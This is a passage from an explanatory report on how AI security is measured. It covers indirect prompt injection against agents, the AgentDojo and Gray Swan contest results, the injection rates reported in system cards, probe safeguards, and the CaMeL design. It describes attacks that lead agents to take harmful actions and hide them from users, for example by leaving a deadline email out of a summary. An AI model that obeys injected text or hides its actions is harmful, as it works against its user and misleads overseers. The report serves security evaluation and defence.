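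Azure and the Perspective API return scores, and the researchers normally flagged a message at 0.5. Other thresholds gave only limited protection, and aggressive ones substantially reduced accuracy on a balanced mix of harmful and harmless text. Human review may not help much either because, as with phishing pages, reviewers who receive only uncertain cases won't see a message that the model rates as harmless with high confidence, unless a user reports it.

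## Language models that read untrusted documents

A moderation model that misreads a disguised message gives it the wrong label, but an AI agent, meaning a language model that can also use tools such as email or a web browser, may follow instructions in the message. Anyone who can get an agent to read their text can therefore try to use its access to files, accounts and contacts against its user.

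### How a document can give orders

A harmless indirect prompt injection works like this:

1. A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe.
2. The assistant uses a tool to fetch the page.
3. The page's author has added a line that asks any AI reading it to end its summary with the word "teapot".
4. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page into one long text, and the model reads all of it.
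5. If the summary ends with "teapot", the injection has worked.

The attack is possible because instructions and outside data reach the model as the same stream of tokens, with no hard boundary between them (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Developers can label the page as outside material and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but the model may not always ignore them.

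In a harmful version, the added line is an instruction to take an action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

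### Why injections have no natural perturbation limit

Like a phishing page, a page with an injection doesn't have to stay close to any original. The injected text can be one polite sentence or ten pages of invented rules. A score comparable to robust accuracy would therefore be

$$\text{Resistance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{z\in Z_i}\;\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the agent does not carry out } g_i \text{ after reading } z\right]$$

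Here *g*ᵢ is the attacker's goal in scenario *i*, and *Z*ᵢ is the set of all texts that fit in the place the attacker controls. Nobody can search *Z*ᵢ thoroughly. The true score could be close to zero for current models, since persistent attackers keep finding texts that achieve their goals.

Tests record what particular attackers achieved under set conditions: where they could write, what they could see, how many attempts they had and what counted as success.

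### How AgentDojo produces a score

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which several defences in earlier sections did well against ready-made attacks, comes from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates four workplaces, each with ordinary tasks for the agent and goals for the attacker. Every task is paired with every goal in the same workplace:

| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals | Combinations |
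|---|---|---|---|
| Office email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Team chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For each combination, the software puts the attack text somewhere the agent will look, such as the description of a bank transfer. After the agent runs, the software checks the state of the simulated workplace, for example whether money has gone to the attacker's account. This check doesn't need a language model to score the answer, so it avoids the scoring errors common in jailbreak tests.

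The benchmark reports three rates: how often the agent completes its tasks without an attack, how often it completes them properly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met. The first two are necessary because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. In the original version, an attack success rate of 10% means that the attacker's goal was met in about 63 of the 629 combinations.

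### Thirteen models in a public competition

Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the contest in which people hijacked all 13 models, wrote their own attacks. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and 464 participants made 271,588 attempts. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8). The main results exclude four scenarios from a trial round, leaving 37.

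Each participant controlled one piece of content, such as a code comment or a product review. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program verified that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final message hid this from the user. Before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, participants could try it and see the response.

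Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successful attacks, which is 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. They calculated success rates per attempt, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so there was no sign that people were running out of working attacks.

The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates and widens the gap between Gemini and Opus. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its message also passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives a final rate of 8.5%. Opus's message passed in only 23.7% of such cases, so its final rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Attacks therefore succeeded about 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus by the full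 definition of success, but closer to eight times as often if only harmful actions are counted. Whether the agent hides the action may matter little to a user whose files it has deleted.

Attacks also succeeded more often against agents that used tools (4.82%) than against those that operated a computer (3.13%) or wrote code (2.51%). Gemini's 8.5% rate was partly due to its 16.2% rate when it operated a computer. The researchers suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they used transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, the more artificial scenarios could exaggerate the risk.

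Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models performed best. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, which also had models in the test, helped with the design or the report. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and shuffled the models' order, so favouritism by the attackers is unlikely to explain the ranking.

### Five ways to score Claude Opus 4.5

Published scores for Claude Opus 4.5 range from below 1% to above 60%. The last row comes from a different Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

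| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Successful attempts out of about 12,000 in the Arena |
| About 2% | Arena attempts in which it carried out the harmful action, hidden or not |
| 2.5% | Successes when researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model |
| 35.1% | Arena scenarios broken at least once (13 of 37) |
| 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | Success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using very strong attacks |

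The first and fourth rows show that Opus's weaknesses were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. Participants made 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have fallen at least once. Only 35% did, though part of that gap may be because participants spread their attempts unevenly. The average combines 24 scenarios in which no attack succeeded with 13 in which about 60 did. A company whose product resembles one of those 13 faces more risk than the 0.5% average.

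The 2.5% includes 44 attacks that participants had originally developed against Opus itself. At least half of them worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes. Without these 44 attacks, the rate would be at most about 1.7%.

### Replaying attacks on other models

The replay test shows how the choice of attacks can make a model look more secure than it is. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 1% of the time. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones could therefore record a success rate near zero and learn very little about how the model would do against better attacks.

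The collection of attacks used for replay is weighted toward those that worked on more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave them attacks on vulnerable models for almost every scenario, but only 44 attacks in total on Opus.

Broad differences between models were similar under live and replayed attacks. Opus remained the most robust model, the Claude family stayed ahead, and the GPT models again did better than most of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest to attack by a wide margin in the competition, but it no longer was under replayed attacks, which worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The limit of nine attacks per scenario may be one reason, because a scenario in which Gemini failed hundreds of times counted no more than one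 in which it failed nine times.

Repeating an attack on the same model didn't always work either. The researchers judged most attacks on a single run, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. One template, with only small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 versions of it.

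### Capability and resistance

More capable models were only slightly harder to hijack, and the difference may be due to chance. The correlation between scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and attack success rates was −0.31 (*p* = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so more capable models could be much harder to hijack or slightly easier.

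Individual comparisons suggest that training matters more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. A buyer can't infer an agent's resistance from its general ability, though a developer's larger model may be a safer choice than its smaller one.

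### How far the rates apply to deployment

Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates "should not be interpreted as measures of model security in real deployment scenarios". Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. The organisers also asked for the developers' separate filters to be switched off, and most models ran without the extended reasoning that many products use.

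For these reasons, the researchers call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection. The bound holds for the attackers' access but not for their skill. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, a model it trained to find such attacks, on a copy of the Arena. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. People had less time to attack GPT-5.1 because it joined the competition late, but the gap is still very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, by contrast, a crowd of people did better than an automated search.

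### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger contest in which the models appeared to do worse. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 of these attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

The contest also allowed direct attacks, in which the participant chatted with the agent. These succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 27.1% for indirect injections. When the goal was to make the agent perform a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A high score against direct attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely read untrusted documents.

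In the Arena, the later of the two contests, Opus 4.5 withstood all attacks in 24 of 37 scenarios. But the Arena had only about 21,000 attempts per model, compared with about 82,000 in the 2025 contest, and the 2025 rules didn't generally require the attack to stay hidden. Those differences alone could produce a large improvement in scores, even if the models were no more secure.

In both contests, attacks on robust models transferred well to weaker ones, and there was no reliable link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. These findings seem more general than any single success rate because the contests used different scenarios and mostly different models.

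When the benchmark built from the 2025 contest was new, ten attempts were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting it because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

### Developers' scores in 2026

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI use a newer Gray Swan benchmark, built from attacks in 2026 competitions. They report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 used 1,130 attacks. The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, with 1,804 attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with 1,810:

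| Model | Success within 15 attempts, July version | Success within 15 attempts, September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not tested | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The two models that appear in both columns were easier to attack on the larger collection, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained easier to attack than Opus 5. Its attack success rate was ten times that of Opus 5 in July and less than six times in September. The ranking of two products therefore seems more stable than the size of the gap between them.

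The models also ran with different protections. Anthropic tested its models with its general safety filters but without its special defences against injection, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than models that participants hadn't attacked.

OpenAI's internal tests give lower attack success rates. Indirect injections from GPT-Red succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold drop. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The two tests measure success differently, which explains part of the gap, but OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so the internal test used a kind of attack that the model had learned to resist.

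For the three sizes of GPT-5.6, the internal and external tests produced opposite rankings. The internal figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and the external ones from the July benchmark:

| Model | Success per attempt, OpenAI's test | Success within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
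| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the hardest of the three models to attack in OpenAI's internal test but by far the easiest for outside attackers. The differences in OpenAI's test are small, so the main conflict between the results is whether Luna is much weaker than Sol. A company that chose by the internal score alone would have picked Luna, which outside attackers beat more than twice as often as Sol.

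The direct and indirect scores for GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper companion to Astra, need similar care. Cross gives 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, and takes the second figure from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. OpenAI describes "substantial improvements" over the previous generation for both GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The 97.13% fits that description, since it would mean that 2.87% of attacks succeeded, down from 3.77% for the previous Sol. But Cross's figure for GPT-6 Luna, 95.80%, would mean that 4.20% succeeded, up from 2.94% for the previous Luna. The test may have changed between generations, or one of the figures may be wrong, so the 97.13% is a poor basis for comparing models.

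### One model in three kinds of work

A single score can also hide large differences between the jobs an agent does. In July, Anthropic tested four models with attacks on coding agents, agents that operate a computer and agents that use a browser. The table gives the success rate per attempt with extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing | Browsing with added safeguards |
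|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |

Mythos 5 was about as hard to attack as Sonnet 5 when coding and harder when operating a computer, but over 30 times easier to attack when browsing. Its coding and computer-use results did not predict its browsing result.

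The added safeguards removed almost all of the differences between the models. An attack has to get past both a program called a probe, which inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a second program that blocks dangerous actions. In Anthropic's September version of the browsing test, the attacks were developed on Claude Opus 4.7 and then replayed on other models. If the July attacks were developed in a similar way, the zeros show that the safeguards stop existing attacks, but are weak evidence that they would stop attacks designed to evade them.

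### A stronger attacker in the same 40 scenarios

The clearest warning about injection scores comes from one change to a coding test. Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trains Shade on earlier Claude models in the same scenarios, then runs it unchanged on new ones. In 2026 the company built a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports both results in its September card:

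| Model | Success per attempt, earlier attacker | Success per attempt, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |

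Opus 5 went from second best to worst under the stronger version of the Shade attacker, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive, since the attacker practises on the same scenarios in which it is scored, and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. But both versions of Shade had that advantage. The low scores under the earlier version were partly due to a weaker attacker.

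Probes cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 by four-fifths, which greatly hinders an attacker who gets only one attempt. But they didn't fully protect the model in any scenario, and in these tests they didn't stop an attacker who got 200 attempts.

Fable 5.1's attack success rates mostly reflect the behavior of another model. When a safety filter flags a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The stronger attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself. All of its successes, about 4,550 in 8,000 attempts, were against Opus 4.8, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% against that model. The filter may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, so the zero isn't a fair measure of Fable 5.1 alone. Still, the filter appears to have made the product easier to hijack, although it was meant to prevent another kind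 of misuse.

The same arrangement probably explains why Opus 5 did worse against the earlier attacker in September than in July. The attack success rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of scenarios broken rose from 13 to 27. In September, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded 7.03% of the time in July, so those answers could account for the whole increase. The score a buyer looks up for a model may therefore come from a different combination of models than the one in the product.

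### Incidents and the models behind them

To check these scores against real attacks, researchers would need to know which model a product used, how many prompt injections the model read and how many worked. Public incident reports rarely include all three.

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers identified in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, is the best-known case. According to Cross, an email with hidden text could make Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking on anything. This shows that an injection can work against a widely used product, but we can't tell from one successful demonstration how often similar emails would fail.

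Other cases have the same limitation. Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its software for building agents. The way the software connected the model's output to tools let an injection run unauthorised code, so no score for the model would have revealed the flaws.

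Reports of losses can also mislead. Cross's article on injection mentions the $40 million that the cryptocurrency company Step Finance lost in January 2026, but adds that no AI agent was involved. The attackers had taken over executives' devices. Adding such cases to a list of AI incidents would provide no evidence about injection.

A public challenge that the developer Simon Willison described in 2026 comes closest to matching a score with a live system. Participants emailed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate was probably below 0.05%.

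That result looks much better than the model's worst published scores. According to VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.6 system card, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic used in later system cards to test agents that operate a computer.

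The comparison is loose because the email agent did a different job. Its instructions also told it never to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email. An ordinary user wouldn't know which secret an attacker wanted, and an injection that asked for something less obviously wrong might have worked. The attackers were volunteers, whereas the system card's tests used an optimised attack. Still, the challenge shows that a model with poor test scores can resist attacks well in a narrow job with clear rules. Willison concluded that recent training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

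### Designs that limit what an injection can do

An agent can also be secure because it lacks the means to do harm, even if the model follows an injected instruction. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs of this kind, which restrict what agents can do and prevent untrusted content from determining what happens next. The designs they cite include CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

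Suppose a user asks an agent to find the delivery date in a florist's email and put it in the calendar. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A first model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program: find the florist's email, extract the date, create a calendar entry.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the date. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
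3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks the rules. One rule might be that text from a private document can't go to an address that the user hasn't approved.

An order in the email to forward the user's inbox may well fool the second model. But the inbox won't be forwarded, because the program has no step that sends email and the second model can't add one. That attack fails whether injections fool the model 2.68% of the time or 90.93%.

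The protection does not stop the florist from writing a false date, which the agent will copy into the calendar, or a hostile page from distorting the summary of its contents. The rules may also be too loose, or so strict that users tire of approving exceptions and start to approve everything.

CaMeL also makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo it completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It works best when the first model can plan the whole job in advance. That is difficult for an agent that operates a computer, since each click depends on what appears on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write out the possible branches beforehand. A hostile page can't add a new step to the plan, but it might still cause the agent to take the wrong branch.

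Progent, the defence that withstood adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo*, checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Such rules help least when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, as in "do everything on the list in this email". The agent then has to decide which items the user would want, so security again depends on the model's judgement.

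## From a score to a deployment decision

A company deciding whether to deploy a model needs to estimate how much harm attackers are likely to do. A robustness score provides at most one part of that estimate, the chance that an attack fools the model. The company also has to work out how many attempts attackers will make, whether they can see the result and try again, how much harm a successful attack would do, and how many attacks its other checks would stop.

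### Many attempts at a low success rate

A very low attack success rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula already used for jailbreaks.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 99%.

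| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

If a developer cuts an attack's success rate from 0.5% to 0.05% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls from 39.4% to 4.9%. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts instead of 100 brings it back to 39.4%. Limits on attempts help only if they are hard to get around. At a 0.5% success rate, a limit of ten attempts per account keeps the chance of success at 4.9% for each account, but someone who opens 100 accounts gets 1,000 attempts.

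The chance of at least one success is the right figure if a single success does most of the damage, as when an agent leaks a password. With payment fraud, every success adds to the loss, so the expected number of successes, *np*, is more useful. If each of 1,000 attempts has a 0.5% chance of success, the expected number is five.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be too high or too low. A file classifier normally gives the same file the same label every time, so sending one altered file 100 times is no better than sending it once. Differences between targets also make the formula too high for a randomly chosen target. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against one product in ten and never against the other nine. The average is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen product have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, instead of the formula's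 39%. The formula is too low for the company that owns the vulnerable product, where the chance is 99.4%.

The chance of at least one success is higher if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Raff, Benaroch and Farris point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) that an attacker who can submit inputs and see the outcomes can build an attack one step at a time. If each attempt raised the success rate by only 0.01 percentage points, from 0.5% on the first attempt to 1.49% on the hundredth, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

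Attackers can also reuse text that works. If 1,000 companies run the same assistant with the same settings, an attacker may need hundreds of attempts to find text that hijacks it, but perhaps only one attempt for each further company. The formula therefore probably overstates the risk from attackers who repeat the same attack without seeing the result, and understates the risk from those who see the result and adapt.

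### A better score and a worse screening system

Other checks can stop an attack that fools the model, but a model with a good robustness score can make those checks less effective. Suppose a file-sharing service receives a million uploads a day, of which 0.1% are malicious, all altered to avoid detection. The service can choose between two screening models. Model X catches 80% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Model Y catches 90% but wrongly flags 3%.

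Files the model flags go to human reviewers, who pick files at random to check. They can check 6,000 a day and recognise 95% of the malicious ones. To avoid delaying customers, the service releases any file they haven't checked within a day.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged, out of 1,000 | 800 | 900 |
| Harmless files flagged, out of 999,000 | 4,995 | 29,970 |
| Total flagged | 5,795 | 30,870 |
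| Share of flagged files that reviewers check | 100% | 19.4% |
| Malicious files stopped | 760 | 166 |
| Malicious files released | 240 | 834 |

Y has the better robustness score, but the service releases about 3.5 times as many malicious files with Y as with X, because false alarms take up most of the reviewers' time.

The service could hold unchecked files instead of releasing them. Y would then let through only 109 malicious files, but the service would also hold about 24,000 harmless ones every day. Hiring more reviewers would help once they could check about 27,400 files a day. If reviewers could check every flagged file, Y would stop 95 more malicious files than X, with about 264 extra reviews for each additional malicious file stopped.

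Y's developer could also raise the score a file needs before the model flags it. That would reduce false alarms, but Y would catch fewer malicious files. A fair comparison would set both models to produce a number of flags the reviewers can handle, then measure how many attacks each catches. The 80% and 90% figures don't provide this comparison, because the two models produce very different numbers of false alarms.

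An automatic second check can reverse the ranking in another way. Suppose a scanner examines every file that the first model passes. It catches 90% of the 200 malicious files that X misses, but only 60% of the 100 that Y misses. Twenty malicious files then get past both checks with X, and 40 with Y. This could happen if Y and the scanner were trained on similar data, since attacks that fool one model often transfer to a similar one. A company that measured the two checks separately and multiplied their miss rates would not notice that Y and the scanner tend to miss the same files.

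### How much accuracy robustness is worth

As with classifiers A and B, whether robustness is worth some loss of accuracy depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues also consider the cost of each kind of mistake and define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model and *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust. Let *q* be the share of inputs that are attacks, *c*ₙ the cost of an ordinary mistake and *c*ₐ the cost of a successful attack.

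They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. The two models then cost the same when

$$c_a\,q\,(A-z)=c_n\,(1-q)\,z$$

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents on attacks, and the right side is the harm from its additional mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to *z* = *qA*. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are hostile, *z* is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

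That result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. Solving the equation for other costs gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting, again starting from 95%:

| Cost of a successful attack compared with an ordinary mistake | 1% of inputs hostile | 0.01% of inputs hostile |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 points | 0.0095 points |
| 10 times as high | 8.7 points | 0.095 points |
| 100 times as high | 47.7 points | 0.94 points |

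If successful attacks cost 100 times as much as ordinary errors and make up 1% of inputs, a robust model would be the better choice even with less than 50% accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank can often recover money it has lent by mistake, but not if a fraudster has moved it abroad.

Their assumption about the robust model is generous, since the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench withstands attacks on only 73.71% of images. If costs are equal and 1% of inputs are hostile, using that figure lowers the acceptable loss from 0.95 to 0.74 points. The equation also leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues estimate can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model.

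### Cheaper ways to remove the risk

In the 2025 version of their article, Raff and colleagues argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for robust models. They reason that attacks are unlikely in many of these applications, and that changing the surrounding system can often reduce the risk at lower cost and without losing accuracy.

One such change is to control who can use the model, for instance by requiring a credit card or a security key. A company can also add hand-written rules, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits in any case. If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of its traffic, provided the auditors would recognise one. But on a service with 10 million inputs a day, that could still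 mean almost 10,000 attacks a day.

Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to eight well-known cases. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, then obtained $77 million with false invoices. Registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key could have prevented much of this without a better face model. In another, attackers copied the spam-filtering model used by the security company Proofpoint and used the copy to develop attacks on the original. Other parts of Proofpoint's detection system still worked, so Raff and colleagues consider the overall risk low.

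They also argue that white-box attacks are usually impractical, because someone with that much access has easier options. A criminal who can break into a hospital's computers to alter a scan could change the patient's record instead. They cite research in which imperfect knowledge cut attackers' success rates from 100% to 33% or less, but secrecy helped less in the tests on deepfake detectors.

Raff and colleagues do recommend work on robust models for three kinds of organisation:

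- those that offer attackers a large reward, such as banks
- those that supply models for other companies to build into their products
- governments and their suppliers

Their case studies add two situations in which robust models are most useful: when thieves have already stolen the data or code behind a model, and when a company ships the model to users who can take it apart. They also expect robustness to matter more over time, because as a company improves its other defences, fooling the model eventually becomes the easiest attack.

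### When the model is the security control

The case for cheaper design changes is weakest for spam filters, malware scanners and moderation models, which companies install because some inputs are hostile. The attacker's main aim is to get past the model, and a successful attack can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. Some of the cheaper changes are also unavailable, since an email provider, for example, can't require a credit card from everyone who emails its customers.

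One of the eight cases, the antivirus product Cylance, supports this view. Cylance combined a machine-learning detector with a list of trusted features that reduced false alarms. Researchers worked out the list from the product and added trusted features to malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues call robust machine learning one of the only viable remedies in this case, because anyone could buy the product and study it.

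They also consider it realistic that attackers with little or partial knowledge of a model will try to evade it, and they see a robust model as an important defence in those cases. The disagreement is therefore narrower than their title suggests, and is mostly about how many applications resemble Cylance's rather than the tax office's.

A screening model has to withstand the changes that its own attackers make, at a false-alarm rate the company can accept. It may need to get better at this without needing a higher score on a standard test. Gmail's secret key, for example, made attacks harder without the large loss of accuracy that came with adversarial training. Raff and colleagues call for benchmarks with threat models that better match real use.

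AI agents that read web pages fall between the two groups. Anyone can publish text for them to read, but designs such as CaMeL limit what an agent can do, which is the kind of change Raff and colleagues prefer.

### The argument that no security meter exists

Some security specialists think that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is secure. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, argues that security emerges from how a whole system's parts work together, so testing one part can't establish it. The paper adds that benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance, and that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it because the test material can end up in training data. It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that it was possible to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without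 completing a single task.

The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on a few kinds of bug and on attacking finished programs from outside. They later examined source code and system design, and eventually assessed how companies develop software. The institute expects AI security to develop similarly and recommends good assurance processes in the meantime. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls the report good in a short post, *On AI Security* (2026).

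The Berkeley finding is only indirect evidence about robustness scores, because it concerns tests of what agents can do, in which a program can exploit flaws in the scoring. A static attack set has a similar weakness because developers can train on it, but a test with a new adaptive attacker has no fixed set of attacks to train on.

The argument about whole systems is stronger. The screening example illustrates it, because changing the number of reviewers can reverse which model is safer. Still, a test can be useful even if it doesn't measure how secure a deployment is, because a successful attack reveals a weakness that engineers can fix. Process standards also have limits, since a company can carry out every recommended review and still deploy a model that attackers easily fool.

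### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

European law doesn't require a particular robustness score either. Under *Article 15*, which the European Commission publishes online, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. High-risk systems include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and safety components in products such as medical devices. A spam filter or chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it takes untrusted input.

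The article uses the three terms differently from most machine-learning research:

- **Accuracy:** The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness:** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup systems are one way to achieve this.
- **Cybersecurity:** The system must resist unauthorised people who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against adversarial examples.

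*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, distinguishes between deliberate and accidental causes of changed outputs, which fall under different paragraphs of Article 15 of the Act. A robust accuracy score measures accuracy under deliberate attack, so it is mainly relevant to cybersecurity, despite its name. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy, but not robust accuracy or an attack success rate. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", without naming cybersecurity.

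These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready:

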